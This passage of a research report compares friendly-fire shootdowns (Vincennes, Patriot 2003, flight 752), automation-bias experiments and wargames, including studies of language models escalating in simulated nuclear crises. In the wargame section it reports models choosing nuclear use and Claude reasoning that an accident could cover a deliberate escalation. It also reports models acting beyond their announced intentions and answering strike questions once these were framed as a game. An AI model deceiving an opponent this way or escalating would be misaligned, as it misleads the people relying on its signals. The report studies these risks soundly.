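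More than nine hours after the engagement, the crew was still reporting that the plane had been a descending F-14. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor, but the inquiry contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The crew had also said in its warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an account from a diplomatic history association, places it in Iranian waters.

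### Patriot batteries in 2003

The crew of Vincennes disregarded accurate data from their system, whereas American Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq trusted software that was wrong. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them by computer, and fires interceptors at them.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying at the battery. The crew queried the jet's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the software classified it as a ballistic missile.

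The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that programmers had based the criteria on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only weapons Iraq was known to have.

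The IFF check failed on both sides. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that the computer fired by itself.

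The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating mode was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which people might react too slowly. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people work with the system, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, because it comes from a detailed reconstruction, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

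The war also shows that even accurate software is dangerous when attacks are rare. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was about 1 in 20,000 sorties. But two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The only one of the 11 targets identified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

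In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked its radar because he thought the battery was an enemy one, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The two sides were allies but misread each other, and a similar loop of reactions might occur between two countries' satellites.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

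At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian commanders expected the United States to strike back. They put air defenses on their highest alert and stationed a mobile missile unit near Tehran's international airport, but the authorities kept the airspace open.

Flight 752 took off for Kyiv at 6:12 a.m. According to *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020), an air defense unit detected the plane just before 6:14. The operator tried to report it 25 seconds later. He fired a missile 20 seconds after that, and a second half a minute later. The plane crashed at 6:18, killing all 176 people on board.

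The unit's crew had moved the launcher that night and failed to realign it with north, so every bearing on the display was 107 degrees too high. (Iran later gave the error as 105 degrees.) The airliner was to the southeast, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The display showed it to the southwest, at 250 degrees, as if it were flying toward Tehran from the direction of Iraq, and the operator mistook it for a cruise missile.

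Iran's rules required the operator to contact a coordination center and forbade him to fire without its order. The center received no message from him, and he fired anyway. An Iranian general blamed congestion or jamming and said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), an analysis by a team with access to classified intelligence, found no evidence of jamming and could not confirm that the operator had sent a message.

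The Canadian team accepted that the operator had probably misidentified the plane, but rejected the idea that he alone was to blame. Nine airliners had left the airport earlier that night, four of them after the time Iran says the unit moved. A misaligned display would have shown those four coming from the wrong direction too, so the unit's commanders should have had several chances to notice the misalignment. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off, but the team thought this unlikely during such a high alert.

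Other parts of the Iranian military knew about the flight and had cleared it to start its engines 17 minutes before takeoff, a precaution meant to prevent this mistake. Its transponder was working. *Command and Control Failures*, a later chapter of the Canadian analysis, notes that a military coordination center had civilian radar data on the plane, but that Iran has not shown whether anyone passed the data to the missile unit.

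### Why these errors ended in fire

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | Flight 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect an attack | Gun battle under way, and warnings of an attack over the July 4 weekend | Iraqi missile attacks during an invasion | American retaliation expected within hours |
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | About 45 seconds from detection |
| Independent information | The ship's own data and USS Sides contradicted the crew | Headquarters had a wider picture but a poor link to the battery | Military centers knew of the flight |
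| Authority to fire | The captain, with an admiral's agreement | The battery's crew, in self-defense | The coordination center, but the operator fired without an order |

All of these crews expected an attack, while the American officers who dismissed the missile warnings of 1979 did not. But Stanislav Petrov also dismissed a warning at a tense time, so expectation alone cannot explain the different responses.

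Shortage of time is another possible explanation, but extra time helps only if somebody uses it to consult a source that does not share the original mistake. Officers took several minutes to reject the nuclear alarms, while the Patriot and Iranian crews had a minute or less. A short delay might well have saved the Tornado. On Vincennes, however, Captain Rogers waited while the aircraft closed from 37 km to about 19 km, and the information reaching him got worse as he waited. The captain of Sides reached a better judgment in the same few minutes.

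The stakes were also different. A mistaken nuclear launch could have started a war that killed millions, so launching required near certainty. A ship's captain who waited too long could lose the ship, and after an Iraqi aircraft hit USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the United States stressed in new rules that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. In the threshold formula, the harm from a miss was high relative to the harm the crews assigned to a false alarm. This helps explain why they fired despite their doubts, but not why they misjudged the probability so badly. The captain of Sides may also have found it easier to stay calm because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

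Delegated authority explains part of the difference, but moving the decision to a higher level would not have been enough. The admiral who approved the Vincennes engagement had no live data link and relied on the ship's reports, so his approval added no evidence. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 also fired after approval, according to the AI Incident Database. In Iran, the operator had no authority to fire, but his equipment allowed it. The duty officers who received false nuclear warnings could start engines and launch command aircraft, but a nuclear attack required decisions by other people. That physical and procedural separation between warning and attack probably mattered more than the rank of the person in charge.

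The comparison with nuclear alarms has a selection problem, because the air-defense cases are famous for the crews' decisions to fire. Air-defense crews track thousands of ambiguous aircraft without shooting. In June 1988, for example, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft near Dubai that proved to be a British Airways flight. The ship's orders nearly caused a collision, but the ship did not fire. There have been far fewer serious nuclear alarms, so their safe record does not prove that missile-warning crews have better judgment.

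### What changed afterward

The Vincennes inquiry recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft, and training crews with drones that fly like airliners. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Better displays address a real fault but have not ended such mistakes. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

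Hawley found no mention of Vincennes in the human-factors documents for Patriot, although specialists had discussed the case widely. Earlier tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. After 2003 the Defense Science Board called for more human control, and the Army developed new software and a larger command team at battalion level. The team's workplace resembled the combat information center on an Aegis ship, the kind of room where the crew of Vincennes had misread their data.

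The best evidence on these reforms comes from a 2006 test of the new software and command team. Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent." The test unit was poorly trained, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed. The Army later began to revise its training to emphasize judgment over drills. Britain's reforms were narrower and easier to check. They included a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF after takeoff.

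Iran's investigators wrote in July 2020 that new military measures had made a repeat "improbable," but the Canadian team objected that Iran had neither specified those measures nor given evidence for them.

### From aircraft to satellites

A satellite usually takes days to approach another, so the target's operator has time to make the checks that these crews missed or skipped. Still, the misaligned Iranian launcher may have been in use for as long as six hours without anyone correcting it. A wrong setting or a label such as "assumed hostile" could also remain in a satellite-tracking system for days, and analysts might interpret each new maneuver to fit it.

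Correct identification would have saved all four aircraft, but identifying a satellite reveals much less about the threat it poses. Trackers knew that Kosmos 2612 was a Russian military satellite but still could not tell what it would do. The captain of Sides provides a better model, because he asked what the aircraft could do to his ship even if it was a fighter. Silence is also weak evidence of hostile intent in orbit, because operators of military satellites often don't explain their maneuvers.

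A satellite approach most resembles these air defense cases in its last minutes. At the speed estimated for Kosmos 2612, the final kilometer takes about six minutes, a little less than the time between the detection of Iran Air 655 and the decision to fire. A fast interceptor might leave the defender only a minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had. To stop it, the defender would have to delegate the decision in advance to a small crew or to software. The result would depend on classification criteria written long before, as it did for the Tornado.

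Most satellites carry no people, so their operators risk less by waiting than a ship's captain did. An operator can often accept the risk of losing a communications satellite rather than fire on an uncertain warning. That risk is much harder to accept for a crewed station or a satellite that warns of nuclear attack.

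## Experiments on how people use machine warnings

The Patriot crews' trust in faulty classifications is an example of automation bias. The Vincennes crew's mistake resembles algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is likely to be better than one's own judgment. A few disasters can't show how common either mistake is, but in an experiment, researchers decide when the advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

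### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten harder rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most of the harder rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

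People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimate that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people further up and 16% for those at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

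However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to defer to an extensively tested adviser. A better measure of judgment is the share of changes that corrected an error. Among people who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

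Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. The earlier results suggest it could get worse first if a short course takes operators from no knowledge of AI to a little.

### Cadets, officers and experts

Future officers did better than civilians of a similar age. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the aircraft test in May 2025, with 702 people aged 25 or under from the original survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the researchers estimate that when the algorithm gave a wrong answer, civilians switched to it 18% of the time and cadets 8%.

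Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons about AI may explain the difference, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the civilians, though the original difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But the civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the adjustment for background in AI may not fully account for three years of change.

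Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful. They write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 1,592 rounds for the civilians and 516 for the cadets, close to the 1,560 and 524 that the design would produce without that filter. If the totals include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant, anyone who gave the right answer and kept it counted as rejecting correct advice.

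Other studies of military personnel give better evidence of aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. The study compares how willing people were to act on the two sources, so it doesn't show how often they would catch the software's mistakes.

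US national security experts showed a similar reluctance in two survey experiments reported in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022). They were less likely to favor military action in a crisis when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. If space commanders react the same way, they would be less likely to respond hastily to an alert from software than to the same alert from an analyst, but they might also hesitate over a correct warning.

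Officers' trust also depends on how precise a system is and whether people share control of it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no meaningful difference. The experiment measured stated attitudes, and officers who say they distrust a system may still follow it in practice.

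### Reliable machines and ignored alarms

Laboratory research on automation bias is older than modern AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to limited attention. People with several things to watch save effort by not checking the machine, so they skip checks most often when they are busy. This leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a real problem because no alarm sounded.

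Better software can make both errors more likely when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still be the better choice. Suppose one program is wrong in 10% of cases and its wary users catch half of the mistakes, so 5% of decisions are wrong. If another program is wrong in 1% of cases and its trusting users catch a tenth of the mistakes, 0.9% of decisions are wrong.

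Visible mistakes lower people's trust in a system. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was usually reliable. Lushenko cites a review that found that high initial trust in AI declines as users see errors. When the errors are false alarms, people may start to ignore the warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

A program can lead people to trust it too much or too little, depending on its alert threshold. One example is the detector from the section on thresholds, with 20,000 approaches, of which 20 are hostile.

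| Benign approaches flagged | False alarms | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 999 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

At the looser setting, operators see about 53 false alarms for every real one. They will probably learn to dismiss alarms quickly, which will nearly always be right, but they may also dismiss a real attack. At the stricter setting, alarms are rare and more than a third are real, so operators have good reason to take them seriously. They may also come to assume that no alarm means no danger, even though the program misses eight of the 20 attacks.

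A crisis can make these habits dangerous. If one approach in 20 is hostile, half of the alarms at the looser setting will be real, but operators who have spent years dismissing alarms may keep doing so. At the stricter setting, 97% of alarms will be real, so operators may stop checking them and treat the 3% that are false as attacks too.

Designers of space systems know about both dangers. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) uses "misuse" for relying on automation in situations it does not suit and "disuse" for rejecting capable automation. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a prototype display meant to show operators of autonomous spacecraft when the software faces conditions outside its training. The paper concludes that more research is needed to learn whether the display leads operators to trust the software the right amount.

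### Uncertainty, explanations and a first opinion

One possible remedy is to tell people how reliable the software is. The aircraft experiments did a crude version of this by telling participants how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. This had little effect on the public, who followed an extensively tested algorithm less than 2 percentage points more often than one still in testing. People with a low opinion of AI in general largely ignored the information. It had more effect on cadets, who changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser, human or machine, compared with 4.6% for one still in testing. A warning display could go further by showing a probability for each approach, but the cadets' results suggest that operators would need training to use it.

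In *Black Box Warfare*, giving participants more detail about the evidence eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers. The researchers also report that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But greater willingness to act on a program's advice is an improvement only if the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

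Language models may make this problem worse, because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that all five models studied overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. People who received input from a model gave more accurate answers, but their overconfidence more than doubled. Current models are much more capable, so the gain in accuracy is probably larger now. The added overconfidence may be a greater concern for a warning center, where an analyst who is too sure of a conclusion might not make the telephone call that would correct it.

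Another proposal is to have analysts record their own judgment before they see the software's score. The aircraft experiments can't show whether this helps, because every participant who received advice had already given an answer. Some participants still switched to a wrong answer, so answering first isn't a complete safeguard.

The main argument for having analysts form an opinion before they see the software's alarm is statistical. Suppose an analyst working alone calls 80% of hostile approaches and 20% of benign ones hostile. If the analyst's errors are independent of the software's, the analyst's agreement with an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 2% to 7% in the peacetime example. If the analyst sees the alarm first and goes along with it, the probability stays at 2%, although the report to the commander will list two sources.

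### From a survey to a warning center

None of these participants had anything at stake in their answers. The West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for finishing the survey, whether or not they answered correctly. It is hard to predict how real danger would change their behavior. A crisis raises the stakes, which tends to make people warier of algorithms, but it also overloads them, which makes them check machines less. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect decisions in a crisis.

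The aircraft experiments also measured participants' first impressions of the adviser. Participants received feedback only during practice, so they could not learn over time whether the adviser was reliable, as operators do after months of false alarms. The experiments tested only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to overlook an attack that the software had failed to report.

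People in a warning center also work within a chain of command, and Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require them to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who followed such a procedure would make the same mistake as one with automation bias, but training the operator to be more skeptical would not solve the problem. Tests with working operators would be more realistic. In May 2026, Space Force and Air Force personnel tried out AI tools for command and control in Las Vegas, and DefenseScoop reported that the tools could significantly improve operations. That trial was a demonstration, not a controlled study of when operators should have rejected the software's advice.

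### How people react to attacks in space

Surveys about space have mostly asked about attacks, which are easier to judge than ambiguous approaches. In a University of North Dakota survey of 173 people, reported by the trade website New Space Economy, 59% would support destroying at least one foreign satellite if an adversary destroyed an American intelligence satellite. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points even if the sample was random. In a 2025 University of Oklahoma poll, 55% of respondents rated physical attacks on satellites by other countries as a very or extremely serious risk, and 69% said the same of cyberattacks such as hacking or jamming. People with these views might well support retaliation for a real attack, but their answers give little indication of how they would react to a satellite that came close and left.

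In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin used a survey experiment to study public support for retaliation after cyber and physical attacks. They argue that escalation depends more on how soon and how certainly the victim can identify the attacker than on the weapon or the damage. If this is also true in orbit, software that identifies a satellite's owner within minutes could change the pressure on a government to respond, even if it provides no information about the owner's intent.

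People also react to a rival's use of automation. The experts surveyed by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than a similar accident involving only human operators. A government whose automated guard satellite damaged another country's spacecraft by mistake might therefore be forgiven less readily than if an officer had made the same error.

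Automation can also make a threat more convincing. In a survey experiment described in War on the Rocks, British members of parliament and the general public read about a Russian invasion of Estonia and a nuclear threat to keep NATO out. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out. This gives governments a reason to advertise automated responses, even though a response to a false alarm would be much harder to stop.

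## Wargames and simulated crises

The participants in those experiments answered alone, and no opponent reacted to their choices. In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders and respond to one another's moves, so one misreading can lead to another. Researchers have run such games about conflict in orbit and about automated forces, and more recently have let language models make the decisions.

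### An unexplained approach to a warning satellite

In November 2016, the Secure World Foundation and CSIS held a game in Washington that included an unexplained satellite approach. The foundation's *Space Crisis Dynamics and Uncertainty Tabletop Exercise* (2017) records the moves. Eighteen people from government, industry and academia formed four teams, each representing a fictional country. They played three scenarios once each. Each scenario had three moves, and teams had 20 to 40 minutes to discuss each one. The organizers decided what happened, using fixed odds of success for each type of attack.

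In one scenario, two nuclear powers, Yellow and Blue, are close to war after a terrorist attack on Yellow's ally, Orange. Yellow's trackers notice that three small objects, cataloged for five years as debris from a Blue launch, have started to move. One arrives beside a Yellow missile-warning satellite, and at about the same time the warning satellite's command link begins to suffer interference. Blue's players know that the objects are inspection satellites and that the one beside the warning satellite is suffering interference too, but neither side knows that the other's satellite is affected.

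Blue's team withdrew all three of its inspection satellites to a safe distance at the end of the first move. Its players later said they had feared a collision with a satellite linked to Yellow's nuclear warning system. In the same move, Yellow launched a cyberattack on Blue's tracking stations. The attack failed, but Blue could trace it. Blue then launched a cyberattack on Yellow's military supply systems. In the third move, Orange ignored Yellow's wishes and sent special forces to destroy Blue's tracking stations, so Blue could no longer control the satellites it had already withdrawn.

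Software that identified the three satellites as inspectors would have been right, and might have calmed Yellow. But Yellow had good reason to be afraid, because Blue had also hidden anti-satellite weapons in the same region, though it had not activated them. An ally committed the scenario's most violent act on the ground after the approach was over, and software that scored the satellites would not have predicted it.

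In another scenario, satellites that looked harmless carried out a real attack. A Blue laser had blinded two of Yellow's imaging satellites. Yellow kept the damage secret, then steered the satellites into two Blue satellites where Blue's ground sensors could not see them. The collisions created several thousand pieces of debris. A program that judged threats by the equipment on board would probably not have flagged the imaging satellites.

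### A game in which the approaches were threats

Sokolski (2022) describes a game about a Chinese economic blockade of Taiwan. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a nonprofit that Sokolski heads, ran the game. More than two dozen people took part, according to SpaceNews. They formed teams for China, the United States, and Japan with other regional allies, and played three moves over two weeks.

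In the first move, set in 2027, the Chinese team placed ten refueling satellites within reach of the satellites that the United States uses to command its nuclear forces. It wanted to deter Washington while keeping some ability to deny that it was making a threat. The American team sent escort satellites and moved the X-37B, an uncrewed military spaceplane, into position to threaten the equivalent Chinese satellites. The exchange resembled the reaction loop between two warning systems, except that the American players had interpreted the Chinese approach correctly.

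The players were more hesitant in the third move, when a Japanese radar satellite began to fall out of orbit and neither the American nor the Japanese team could establish why. They discussed a summit, temporary interference with Chinese satellites, more escorts, and sharing data from American satellites. They also considered striking targets on the ground but could not agree on any, because they feared escalation. Meanwhile, China kept launching spacecraft until it had 108 in position near American and allied satellites.

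Sokolski concludes that the United States should station "bodyguard" satellites in advance. That advice fits the game, whose designers assumed that China would use close approaches to coerce its rivals. The game can't show how often real refueling satellites would be used for coercion, or how China would react if bodyguards surrounded one that wasn't.

Much larger military games might provide better evidence, but little about them is public. The US Space Force and nine partner countries finished a two-week game in August 2025 with more than 350 participants (Kalloo Sanes, *Schriever Wargame 2025 strengthens international partnerships, shapes future space operations*). An earlier game in the series involved about 600 people over four days. *Hard Lessons at the Schriever Wargame*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the adversary in that game swiftly disabled an American ally's space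 and cyber systems, so the players had no doubt that an attack was under way. Defense One (2026) reported that US Space Command has also run a game about a nuclear weapon in orbit but did not disclose the findings.

### People commanding automated forces

None of these published accounts describes players who relied on software to interpret an approach. However, RAND gave players automated forces in a wargame described in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players could choose among autonomous settings for their systems, and they used these to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signs that the other side wants to de-escalate.

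These findings suggest that a commander who switches to a more autonomous setting to look determined also gives up time to reconsider, just when a mistake would do the most harm. But the evidence comes from a single game, and RAND calls the report exploratory. The machines in the game also took actions, whereas a program that only labels a maneuver leaves the response to people. RAND's finding on speed would apply to such a program if officials had agreed in advance to act on its labels, or felt they had to keep up with its alerts.

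Officials may accept interpretation software more readily than other new technology. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a report by the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS, describes eight exercises that the program ran in 2019 with nearly 150 people. In each exercise, a team of technical experts proposed ways to collect information during a crisis with China or North Korea, and a team playing senior officials approved or rejected them. The players in the officials' role approved an AI tool for analyzing intelligence in eight of nine cases, but drones in only 31 of 50. They wanted the tool to be tested before a crisis and operators to have high confidence in it.

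The technical teams were surprised by how cautious the officials were. The officials worried about what each sensor would signal to the other side, and even when they approved small satellites, they wanted a diplomatic message to accompany the launch. In the China scenario, only half of their decisions on small satellites that would observe others at close range were approvals. Analysis software probably seemed safer because a rival cannot see it. But the officials only decided whether to use the software, and did not have to act on a wrong answer from it.

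### Language models in command

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the design. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and on each turn the models picked from 27 actions ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. Rivera and colleagues scored the actions by severity, giving violent and nuclear ones far more weight than posturing. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. All five escalated early on in every starting condition, and none had de-escalated by the end.

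*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares 107 national security experts with model-simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes in how the scenario was framed.

Those models are now obsolete. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

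The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a value that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each of four points on this scale, as a share of its 14 appearances.

| Model | Nuclear threats or displays (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat of strategic strikes (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
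|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

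Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. An accident occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. Claude reasoned that an unintended escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one, because the opponent would assume both were planned. A government whose satellite had strayed toward another might similarly decide that it was useful to look dangerous, and choose not to explain the mistake.

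Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done the same under those rules. Other evidence on that point is mixed. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, experts were less aggressive than the models. Players in the Secure World Foundation's game used cyberattacks freely but were reluctant to destroy satellites. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model-run crises in which nuclear use usually stayed limited, and its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

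### How much the wording matters

The same model can behave very differently when the scenario changes. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 on the 1,000-point scale, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

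League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a similar effect from giving a model a goal. They placed AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. The players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference from Payne's study mattered.

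The language of the prompt may also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The researchers kept the earlier rounds the same and changed only the language. The advice in the paper's full title is to ask in Japanese. Allies who consulted the same model about the same crisis in different languages might therefore receive conflicting advice. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

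Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Payne looks for the cause in the models and their training. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. League and Dawson suspect the rules of the games. If they are right, the high rates of nuclear use result more from how researchers set up the games than from the models, and a military could reduce the danger by choosing a model's objectives carefully.

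### Choosing an action and judging an event

Most of these studies test a model that chooses what a country should do. Warning software only assesses what another country has done or is about to do. A model that acts aggressively when playing a leader might still assess a satellite approach accurately, because in that task it has no territory to win or reputation to protect. Even accurate warnings could contribute to a war if the people who received them overreacted.

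The forecasts in Payne's games come closest to testing judgment. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Under deadlines, some forecasts failed badly. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini treated this as a sign of restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a far more extreme action, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

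Claude's behavior would have misled a forecaster in a similar way. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the nuclear range it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Software that learned how far to trust an operator's explanations from years of routine conduct could likewise trust them too much in a crisis.

The AstroMind scenarios test models on judging satellite maneuvers, but nobody has to act on the answers. Researchers have therefore mostly tested interpretation and response separately, although the risk of escalation depends on how the two combine.

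### What a game can and cannot measure

Games are good at revealing ways a crisis might unfold that planners had not considered, such as an ally attacking after the satellites have left. Panda and Reddie argue that much of a wargame's value comes from learning how and why people reach their decisions, which players can explain in the discussion afterward. They add that games between language models provide this kind of evidence about the models, but not about people.

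A wargame cannot establish how likely such a crisis is. The Secure World Foundation's approach scenario was run only once, with one set of players. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of Payne's 21 games. If those games were independent and alike, that result would imply a true rate between about 76% and 99.9%, at 95% confidence, but only for the same models, scenarios and rules. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times repeats its biases in every run.

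Wargames also make attacks seem more common than they are. Players know that the organizers have planned for something to happen, so they have reason to expect trouble, and League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias toward action. A team may be right to treat every satellite approach in a game as a likely attack, but the same assumption would be badly wrong in peacetime.

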